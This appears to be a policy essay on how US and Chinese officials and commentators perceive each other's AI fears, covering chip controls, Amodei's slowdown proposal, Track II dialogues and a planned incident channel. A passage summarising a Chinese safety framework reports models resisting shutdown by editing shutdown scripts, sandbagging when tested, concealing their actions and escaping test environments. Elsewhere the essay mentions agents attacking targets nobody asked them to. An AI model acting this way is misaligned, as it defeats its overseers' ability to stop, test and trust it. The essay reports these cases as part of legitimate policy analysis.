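The explanation still does not reassure Beijing, partly because the rule identifies customers by where they or their parent companies are headquartered. If a Chinese company wants to train a homework assistant in Malaysia, its supplier may need the same licence as it would to serve a company that works for the army. The exemption for recommender systems protects some ordinary business, but not companies that train advanced models for civilian customers.

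American politicians also describe a wider purpose for the chip controls. In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomes the restriction partly because it protects American leadership in the race for superintelligence. A Chinese official who reads this has grounds to think that Washington would want the controls even if China's army never used the chips.

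The rule was also poorly timed, appearing on the day Donald Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi on 19 November. Two months earlier, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

Before American participants tell a workshop that the chip controls are meant to limit military use, they could ask themselves whether they would lift the controls if they were certain that only civilians would use the chips. If they would not, their Chinese counterparts are right that the controls have another purpose. The Americans would be more believable if they admitted this and then explained which military uses worry them most.

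### Disruption at home

Chinese officials also fear what AI could do to society, whoever builds it. TC260 warns that AI could disrupt humanity's social structures, culture and ethics, and that models may produce illegal information. Xiao mentions jobs, education and the protection of children. This fear accompanies the view that the state must supervise AI services closely, for example by making companies register their models and control what the models produce.

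Xiao thinks these social problems may be the least politically sensitive subject for the two governments. That is plausible for jobs and children, but content control would be much harder to discuss because China bans political speech that American law protects.

The fear of disruption involves the United States more directly when the threat is cyberattacks. TC260 warns that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex attacks, and that traditional defences may fail against them. It adds that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of cyber capabilities. If American models find flaws in Chinese software before Chinese models do, China will be at a disadvantage.

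### What Chinese officials say about loss of control

In his July speech, Xi said governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence, he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American export controls.

Xi returned to the subject at the end, saying that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against *shikong* (loss of control), according to the Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026). *Shikong* is clearer than his earlier phrase "secure and controllable", which Kimmel warned could also refer to dependence on foreign technology. When Xi met Trump in November, three days after the chip rule, he again said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts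 to steer China-US relations* (2026).

*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) reports that officials released the framework on 14 September at a cybersecurity event in Jinan. According to the preface, AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better system, which then does the same for its successor. If each round takes less time than the last, people may not have time to test one system before the next arrives. The preface raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress could go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

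The framework also describes behaviour that developers have already reported:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems in order to improve their scores.

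The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July. The committee says such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, interrupt it or trust the results of its tests.

Parts of the framework repeat Xi's speech word for word, including the phrase about human control. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, also used very similar language about preventing loss of control on 15 September. Chinese officials are expected to repeat their leader's words, so these statements are not independent evidence that each speaker is worried. The examples of disabled shutdown scripts and hidden abilities are more informative because they do not come from the speech, and they show that someone on the committee had studied the technical problem.

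The framework describes promoting AI innovation as the "first priority", but it also calls for prompt action against risks to human survival and for research into shared principles on catastrophic risks.

### How many people share this concern?

Only a few months earlier, loss of control had seemed a remote subject to many Chinese people who make or follow AI policy. In May 2026, Geopolitechs reported that policymakers and people in industry were still mainly interested in practical questions, such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Americans had privately complained that the official talks in 2024 did not seriously address the risks of the most advanced models.

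The framework suggests that at least some officials now take these risks more seriously, though they do not necessarily expect a catastrophe. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* finds that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, and expect technical standards, regulation and state oversight to contain the danger. An American who begins with human extinction may therefore get a less useful answer than one who asks how to stop an AI agent that ignores a shutdown command.

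Chinese specialists' concerns seem closer to American ones. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they describe and rank them. Tse works on AI safety, so he probably knows the Chinese researchers who care most about it.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, said at a panel in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between China and the United States were damaging cooperation on AI risks. Xiao, another foreign policy expert, worries that one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate. She recommends that agencies in both countries name emergency contacts.

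Xiao notes that heads of Chinese AI companies, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, have also begun to discuss artificial general intelligence in public and to stress safety evaluation. Their companies' interests are harder to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers promote models that anyone can download, partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. But TC260 warns that users can remove their safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy after release.

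Chinese state media are the weakest evidence of what experts and officials privately fear. In September the Global Times warned that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control. The newspaper was using this warning, which may be correct, to argue for including China.

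## Are the American and Chinese fears mirror images?

The fears are partly mirror images. In both countries, officials and commentators describe their own AI work as defensive and the other country's as a bid for dominance. But the United States has the stronger models and controls the supply of the best chips. Chinese officials and commentators therefore complain about something Washington is already doing, while their American counterparts worry more about what China would do if it got ahead.

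### Bronfenbrenner's conversations in 1960

The idea of a mirror image between rivals goes back to Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-speaking American psychologist who visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960. He travelled without an official guide and talked to strangers in public places. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reports that their view of the United States was disturbingly like the American view of the Soviet Union. People on each side believed much the same things about the other:

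- They are the aggressors.
- Their government exploits and deceives its people.
- Most of their people do not really support it.
- They cannot be trusted.
- Their policy verges on madness.

Bronfenbrenner thought people interpret an enemy's actions to fit what they already believe about him. In his example, American schoolchildren saw photographs of Soviet roads lined with young trees. Some supposed that the trees hid whatever lay beyond the road, or that planting them made work for prisoners. The same children thought Americans planted trees along their roads for shade.

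Bronfenbrenner also thought the two images reinforced each other. A government that expects an attack arms itself and refuses concessions, which the other side takes as further proof of aggression. Each ends up behaving as its rival expected, often against its own wishes. Herz's security dilemma is similar, but it can arise even between governments that see each other accurately, because neither can be sure what the other will want in ten years. Bronfenbrenner put more of the blame on distorted beliefs, which people might correct.

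His evidence was thin because he spoke to whoever would talk to him that summer, and Soviet citizens had good reason to give a foreigner the official line. The 2016 surveys by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek are better evidence for the pattern between Americans and Chinese. Both publics saw their own side as defensive and the other as offensive. But a survey cannot show whether such views make governments act more aggressively.

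### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the head of Anthropic published an essay that people in both Washington and Beijing read as a threat to their own country. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and agents in the attack on Hugging Face had hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

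Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines for making them out of Chinese hands, and to act against smugglers and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He thought these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. That sentence reached many foreign readers through state media, including Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China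 AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Russian reprint of Chinese coverage.

If American laboratories slowed down alone, China could catch up, while tighter American chip controls would put it further behind. Amodei wanted both the slowdown and the controls, so that the United States could take more time over safety without losing its lead. A Chinese reader could see that this plan would slow China down twice, once because it lacked chips and again if it joined the global agreement.

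### How Americans read it

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both endorsed the slowdown. Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Altman said his company would take similar steps.

Trump also responded to the calls for a slowdown, but thought one would help China. The next day he said, "We're leading China in AI," and added that "whoever wins AI wins" (The Standard, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). On Monday he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

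Amodei had anticipated this objection. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. He proposed chip controls to make such a refusal less dangerous, but Trump did not mention them in his reported remarks.

Other Americans suspected a commercial motive. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to protect itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, though Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. Chinese state media made both accusations too, so distrust of the essay was not limited to Chinese readers or people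 hostile to the United States.

### How Chinese readers understood it

In a short reply, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Stan reports that the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". KPBS describes similar remarks by the Commerce Ministry as a reply to the American accusations about distillation, made a few days before the essay appeared, so the ministry may have been answering the US government and not Amodei.

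China Daily focused on the agreement between the three American executives, calling it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, China Daily thought Americans were turning to software restrictions because chip controls had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. But it welcomed the planned dialogue on AI safety and said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

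The Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" "packed with containment provisions" in an editorial. It counted twelve mentions of China and treated the passages on chips and the American lead as the real message. The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

Another Global Times article, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), suggested that Anthropic had a financial motive. It appeared one day after news that the company hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that Anthropic could present any future weakness in revenue as responsible restraint. By quoting Sacks's complaint, the article also presented the Chinese suspicion as one that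 Americans shared.

On 17 September the Chinese business site Huxiu published a more detailed commentary, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026). It compares the proposed joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have a guest murdered. Under the American plan, governments would test models, monitor computing power and have third parties verify the results. The commentary predicts that American industry standards would become the template for these rules and limit China's ability to catch up. If China refused to join, Americans could accuse it of shirking its responsibility for AI safety.

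Huxiu's writer, Li Yuhua, looks for the interests behind each American position, much as a workshop facilitator would. He thinks Anthropic wants its safety expertise to become the industry standard, OpenAI wants more time to earn back its investments, and Musk's AI company would get a chance to catch up. Li describes the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma: all want a rest from an expensive race, but none dares to stop first. He accepts that recent incidents have given Anthropic's warnings some support, but he gives much less space to the possibility that Amodei is frightened.

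| Reader | What he or they took as the real message | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Musk | Leading companies should slow down | They should do it together |
| Trump | American companies should slow down | China would overtake the United States |
| Sacks | AI companies should agree on common rules | Large companies would shut out smaller ones |
| China Daily's editors | American companies should coordinate | They would write rules without China |
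| Global Times' editors | The United States should keep its lead and its chip controls | Safety is a cover for containment |
| Li Yuhua | China should join a verified slowdown | The invitation is a trap |

Trump and the Global Times each focused on the part of the plan that would hurt their own country and concluded that the other country would benefit. Both parts were in the essay, but each side mistook one part for the whole plan.

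Some Chinese commentators went further and denied that Americans disagreed about slowing down AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that experts saw the same aim of containing China behind both Amodei's proposal and the government's refusal to slow down. Yet Trump was calling the slowdown a conspiracy, and Sacks was attacking the companies that supported it. Lieberthal and Wang had noticed that people in both countries tend to assume the other side is following a common plan.

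### What happened afterwards

The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that "no company will actually slow down", but an announcement at the end of November counts against this. In a second essay, Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The company would also delay pretraining, a stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

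These delays are modest, and the waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's share price also rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so a sceptic could still say that restraint was good for business. But a company that only wanted others to slow down would have had no reason to delay its own model.

Events supported the Chinese readers more on chips. In September Amodei had asked Washington to restrict Chinese access to data centres abroad, one of the measures that worried Chinese readers. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that did so, while the legal limits on American laboratories remained a proposal. There is no evidence that the essay caused the rule.

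Bronfenbrenner's theory describes how this could turn into a cycle. Amodei wants chip controls partly because he fears that China will not slow down. Chinese commentators conclude from the controls that the talk of safety is insincere. If that persuades Beijing to refuse a joint slowdown, Americans will take the refusal as proof that they needed the controls.

The cycle was not complete by early December. The two governments agreed to a dialogue in September despite the quarrel over the essay, and both leaders kept talking about human control of AI. Governments can cooperate on something they both want even when they distrust each other's motives.

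### Where the fears match

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Chen Yixin, the head of China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, published his own. Amodei had described a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else. According to KPBS, Chen pointed to the powerful models of Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex hacking. He said this endangered China's critical infrastructure.

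Each man feared what the other's country could do with better AI and presented his own country as the one that had to protect itself. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, describes a common fear behind such statements, saying both governments want to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

Bronfenbrenner's fourth belief, that the other side cannot be trusted, also persists. Americans fear that China would cheat on an agreement, and Chinese observers fear that a later American president or Congress would abandon it.

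Chinese and American commentators also explain each other's fears in ways that make the fears easier to dismiss. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told Qi that Americans assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others". An American could say the same about Chinese fears of containment. Zhou may be right about some Americans, but his explanation gives a listener no reason to ask what China would do with a lead.

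### Where they do not match

The clearest difference is that American chip controls already exist. A Chinese engineer who complains of technology denial can point to rules that limit what his company may buy, while an American who fears Chinese dominance has to predict how Beijing would use an advantage it does not yet have. That prediction may be right, but it involves much more guesswork than the engineer's complaint.

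Amodei said that he wanted to hold China back, so Chinese readers did not need to distort his words to reach that conclusion. Their inference that his concern about safety was a pretext was weaker, because a person can fear both runaway AI and Chinese power.

Each side also has its own theory of when the two countries will cooperate. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would help them engage Chinese experts on safety. Some Chinese analysts believe the reverse, that Washington offers talks when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. If they act on that belief, a growing American lead will make them more suspicious of an invitation to talk. Anthropic's argument would need evidence that Chinese experts become more cooperative as they fall behind. In *The Race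 to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage and thinks Amodei does not address this properly.

The lead may be too small for either theory to matter much. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, which Qi quotes, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The American advantage in chips is larger.

Chen's essay contains another fear with no close American equivalent. He wrote that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", which includes the rule of the Communist Party. Americans worry about foreign propaganda and about autocrats using AI, but American officials do not expect losing a dispute over AI policy to bring down the constitution. A Chinese official may therefore consider an AI tool a threat to the regime even if an American considers it an ordinary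 product.

Published reactions also make Chinese opinion look more uniform than it may be. Americans attacked Amodei from several directions, and some defended him. Most of the Chinese experts who commented spoke to state newspapers, which chose whom to quote. Bronfenbrenner could at least ask strangers what they thought, though they may not have felt free to answer honestly.

### Shared fears in policy documents

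Fearing a rival is different from sharing a fear with it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared fears in *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read more than 40 American and Chinese government policies and company rules in the original languages, and compared which risks these documents covered and how each country proposed to govern AI.

A comparison of American and Chinese documents found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the transparency of algorithms and reliability of AI systems. Documents from both countries also supported involving many groups in governance and using AI to improve safety.

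The overlap suggests there are subjects on which neither side would have to persuade the other that a problem exists. It is weak evidence about mutual suspicion, because a company's rules for reliable software need not mention the other country. Governments can also use the same words for different things, as with "controllable" AI. The study also predates the quarrels of 2026, though there was an example of overlap that September. Two days after Amodei warned that AI was starting to improve itself, China's standards committee published a warning about the same process.

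### Is there really a race?

Critics of the mirror-image idea can also object that the two countries are not pursuing the same goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between the United States and China to build AGI is largely a Western one, with little evidence that Chinese leaders had made AGI their goal. If he is right, Americans who see China as a fellow racer are partly projecting their own aims onto it.

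The claim that the United States and China are in an AI race could do harm even if it is wrong. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) warns that talk of a race can encourage developers to neglect safety and make cooperation harder. Such talk can also start a real race. If Washington restricts chips because it believes China is racing, Beijing has more reason to spend heavily on its own chips and models, and Americans can then cite that spending as evidence that China is racing.

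Bauschard makes a different criticism. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities a "lead in AI" covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. He doubts that a slightly better model leads to military domination, since energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which assumes that the country that builds AI first will control it, even if the AI is powerful enough to outweigh all those factors and may escape human control.

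The claim that the race story is Western is right about AGI but goes too far if it means that China is not competing. The Chinese government's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Global Times itself boasts that Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face. JPMorgan analysts, whom Qi quotes, say that the United States still leads in capability while China competes on cost, openness and distribution. Because the two countries measure different things, both could believe they are winning, or both could believe they are losing.

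### Does "mirror image" mean equal fault?

Many people dislike the term "mirror images" because it seems to put both sides equally in the wrong. An American may object that a democracy and a one-party state do not pose the same danger, and a Chinese participant that only one of the two countries is cutting off the other's supply of chips.

Matching beliefs do not have to be equally true. In August 1939 the German government accused Poland of aggression, while Poles feared a German attack. Each side called itself the defender, but only Germany was preparing an invasion. An outsider could not have worked out which side to believe from the similarity of their claims.

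The same side can be right about some things and wrong about others. In the 1980s, Americans were right about the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk and wrong about the lasers at Sary Shagan. Claims about AI also need to be judged separately. Chinese speakers are right that some Americans want to slow China down, but they have little evidence that all American concern about safety is a cover for this. Americans have good reason to expect that a powerful China would use AI for military purposes, but much less evidence of a secret AGI programme.

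A fear can be accurate and still lead to a bad policy, so showing that a fear is accurate does not settle who is to blame. Even if Beijing has understood the chip controls correctly, it can still choose between building its own chips, negotiating and refusing to discuss safety. Washington can also choose how to respond to a real Chinese threat.

The objection still has some force when the stronger side uses the term. If an American tells Chinese colleagues that "we both have the same fears", they may think he is trying to excuse controls that only Washington imposes. He would do better to admit that difference before pointing out what the two sides have in common.

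## What have US-China talks on AI revealed about these fears?

Americans and Chinese who meet to discuss AI report that both sides fear its use by terrorists and criminals and fear drifting into a conflict because of it. Scientists from the two countries have also warned together about losing control of AI. Much less is public about what each country fears from the other. Chinese officials have complained about American restrictions, but outsiders do not know whether those officials explained what they expect the restrictions to do to China, or whether any American admitted to being afraid of falling behind.

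Most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from participants, who are often not allowed to say who said what and who have reasons to present their own meetings as useful. There seems to be no public transcript or independent evaluation of any of the talks. Outsiders can be fairly sure that someone voiced a fear if a participant reports hearing it or a government publishes it. Otherwise, they have to infer fears from the agenda or from the people each government sent.

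### What each side wanted from Geneva

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In the usual American account, Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks from advanced AI, while Beijing sent foreign-policy officials who were concerned with export controls.

The two delegations seem to have had different ideas of what the meeting was about. The Americans saw it as a chance to compare how each government judged and managed the dangers of the most capable models. The Chinese saw it as part of a wider argument about how the United States treats China, and Singer reports that they hoped to get the chip controls lifted. An American who wanted to talk about testing models would have found Chinese complaints about chips a distraction, while a Chinese diplomat could have wondered why he should discuss the safety of advanced AI with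 a government that was trying to keep China from getting the chips needed to build it.

Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at the Brookings Institution, calls the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He blames poor diplomatic preparation, which let the two sides arrive with different expectations about the agenda and results. Hass had left government by 2024, so his judgement is second-hand. Kimmel, a former diplomat, recalls that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated issues.

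In statements published after the talks, China objected to American restrictions on its AI, and the United States expressed concern about misuse of AI, including by China. The fear behind China's complaint has to be inferred. Beijing's choice to send diplomats is only weak evidence that it cared little about extreme risks, because foreign ministries often lead talks with other governments whatever the subject.

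Kelman's rule that a group must define the problem before anyone offers solutions would have exposed this mismatch early.

The meeting may still have been useful. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, describes this agreement as a product of the Geneva dialogue. Neither president had to give up anything on chips to reach the agreement. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for about two years.

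### What Brookings and Tsinghua participants report

Unofficial talks continued in the meantime. Concordia AI counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The count includes talks with Western countries besides the US, so it does not show how often Chinese experts met Americans. It also does not measure how candid they were.

Brookings and Tsinghua University have held one of the longest-running US-China dialogues on AI and national security since 2019. Participants include Hass and R. David Edelman, both former US officials, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. Edelman says the dialogue depends on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other. Participants can explore an idea before either government has a policy on it, and both governments can deny any connection with the result.

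Hass and Edelman describe several shared fears:

- AI could help the two countries "sleepwalk" into a conflict that neither wants.
- Terrorists or other non-state actors could use AI to make biological weapons.
- Hackers could use it to attack critical infrastructure.

Edelman says he has heard the second fear from Chinese participants as well as others. He gives more weight to something else he has heard "out of Beijing", that AI is developing too fast for China's government to keep up. Americans often say this about their own government, but Chinese policymakers usually describe AI as powerful and governable. A Chinese official who said it would be admitting a weakness, which makes the remark more informative than a general call for safety. Edelman does not reveal who said it or whether he heard it in the dialogue.

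All three fears in the list concern accidents or third parties, so a participant can raise them without accusing the other country. Hass and Edelman mention distrust and political tension, but they do not describe anyone explaining a fear of containment or of Chinese cheating. Participants may have discussed these fears in confidence, or avoided them to keep a difficult meeting going.

Xiao's published warning about mistaking a malfunction for an attack resembles Edelman's worry about sleepwalking into conflict. The two have probably discussed it, but their views could also be similar because they read the same research.

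Hass says that progress over the seven years has been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden improvement. He doesn't explain what made the good meetings better, which is what an organiser would most want to know. Edelman argues that Track II helps because busy officials lack time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies but can use other people's ideas. He doesn't claim that it gives anyone better access than official talks. His argument is reasonable, but both men have worked on the dialogue for years and were answering a question about why cynics should take it seriously.

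### Scientists who signed the same warning

The clearest joint statements about loss of control come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading computer scientists from China and Western countries. The group first met in England in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both Turing Award winners.

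At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. An AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, take steps to gain undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. It also should not deceive its developers about what it can do or whether it would cross one of the other lines.

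These scientists voiced their fear of losing control under their own names, two months before the Geneva talks. So some people in China did worry about extreme risks, even though Chinese diplomats were interested in export controls, but those who worried most were in different meetings from the diplomats. In September 2026 China's standards committee also warned about self-improvement and deception, but there is no evidence that these dialogues prompted the warning.

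The organisers invited scientists who already took such dangers seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese or American scientists in general believe. A joint statement also leaves out whatever the signatories could not agree on. A Chinese scientist could sign the red lines while believing that the United States wanted to hold China back, and an American could sign while expecting the Chinese government to ignore them. Neither would have had occasion to say so, because the Beijing text was about what machines might do.

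### Three Americans in Shanghai and Beijing

In April 2026 three American specialists went to China for six days to argue that loss of control is one of the most serious dangers of AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) is their account of the trip. They spoke at a forum at Fudan University in Shanghai and another in Beijing, and talked privately with researchers, officials and people from industry.

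Each presented a different part of the argument:

- Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, used Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint.
- Karson Elmgren, a researcher who once worked at OpenAI, explained how developers can monitor an AI system, study its inner workings and use other AI systems to help oversee it.
- Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who had served on the National Security Council, presented a method from intelligence work, in which analysts look for early warning signs of a crisis. He applied it to loss of control.

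The three write that they "listened carefully" and learned that there was a basis for a structured dialogue, but they report almost nothing their Chinese counterparts said. They write that the Americans voiced a fear of loss of control, but not whether the Chinese shared it, thought it exaggerated or wanted to talk about chips.

Confidentiality may explain this, since nobody can attribute a remark made over dinner. But a ban on naming speakers would still allow the article to summarize the objections its authors heard. The article was also written for Americans and appeared as Trump was about to meet Xi in Beijing. It argues that working with China on shared risks is "not a concession", answering a complaint its authors were likely to hear in Washington.

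Some Chinese specialists published their views in the same weeks. They did not say these things in the talks, so their views are only a guide to what the Americans might have heard. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises an article by Cai Cuihong, who works on AI governance at Fudan. She observes that when each country seeks safety through a technological lead, both may become less secure, which is the security dilemma. She includes loss of control among the subjects suitable for cooperation, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment rules that the United States alone had defined. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

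Cai's article connects two fears that published accounts of meetings usually treat separately. She takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and she worries that Americans will use that risk to justify restrictions. An American who hears only the second point could mistake it for a refusal to discuss safety, even though she proposed exchanging accident reports and methods of testing models.

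The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy institute in Beijing, also warned in a May essay that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world in governing AI. The institute was both expressing fear and claiming equal rank with Washington, and the essay does not make clear which mattered more to it.

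### A dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but the first formal session did not take place until 20 September, in New York.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the session. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents, and the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion. A commerce ministry spokesman called the session the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

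The two governments had moved talks on AI from diplomats and security officials to tariff negotiators. This may make the dialogue more durable, because both leaders want the trade talks to continue. It also puts AI safety next to trade bargaining, although Kimmel had suggested leaving export controls in the economic channel and discussing safety separately. This arrangement could reinforce the suspicions of Chinese participants who suspect that safety is a cover for competition, and of Americans who fear a "chips for safety" deal.

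At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced the dialogue under their different names. Their descriptions of it, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical apart from "SI" in one and "AI" in the other. Both promised an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The article traces the American name to Trump's dislike of the term "AI", so the difference reveals little about what either government fears. It could still mislead a Chinese reader into thinking Washington wanted to discuss only AI far more capable than humans, which is what researchers normally mean by "superintelligence".

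The two presidents had partly swapped the positions their delegations took in Geneva. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Someone who prepared for a new meeting by studying the Geneva talks could wrongly expect the Americans to raise extreme risks and the Chinese to change the subject.

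| Meeting in 2026 | What the American side said about it | What the Chinese side said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The two countries would set up an AI dialogue, with no details of its subjects |
| New York, 20 September | The United States proposed an alert system for incidents | This was the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations |
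| Washington, late September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI | The two countries should keep AI under human control |

### What the incident channel is for

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is one of the few official statements about a danger that arises between the two countries. Bessent did not say what kind of misunderstanding he meant.

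Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, raises the possibility that AI agents from one country could get into sensitive infrastructure in the other. He says it is unclear how the first government could then assure the second that this was not a deliberate attack, even if it was telling the truth.

A telephone line alone would not solve this. Kimmel recalls that after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for such crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. China has also suspended other channels to show anger, including several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials therefore have reason to fear that nobody would answer, though they do not mention this fear in any of their statements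 about the new channel.

Chinese officials might have the opposite worry, that reporting an accident would give Washington evidence against a Chinese company. This is an inference from their wider suspicion of American motives. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that there is no public information on who staffs the channel or how an alert would be handled. Each government could learn a good deal about the other's fears by asking what would make the other hesitate to use the channel.

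### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced on television that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Xi's published remarks about human control, quoted from Xinhua in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), were more general than the agreement Bessent described. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary included no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The presidents may have agreed on more than Beijing chose to publish, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like a firmer agreement than it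 was.

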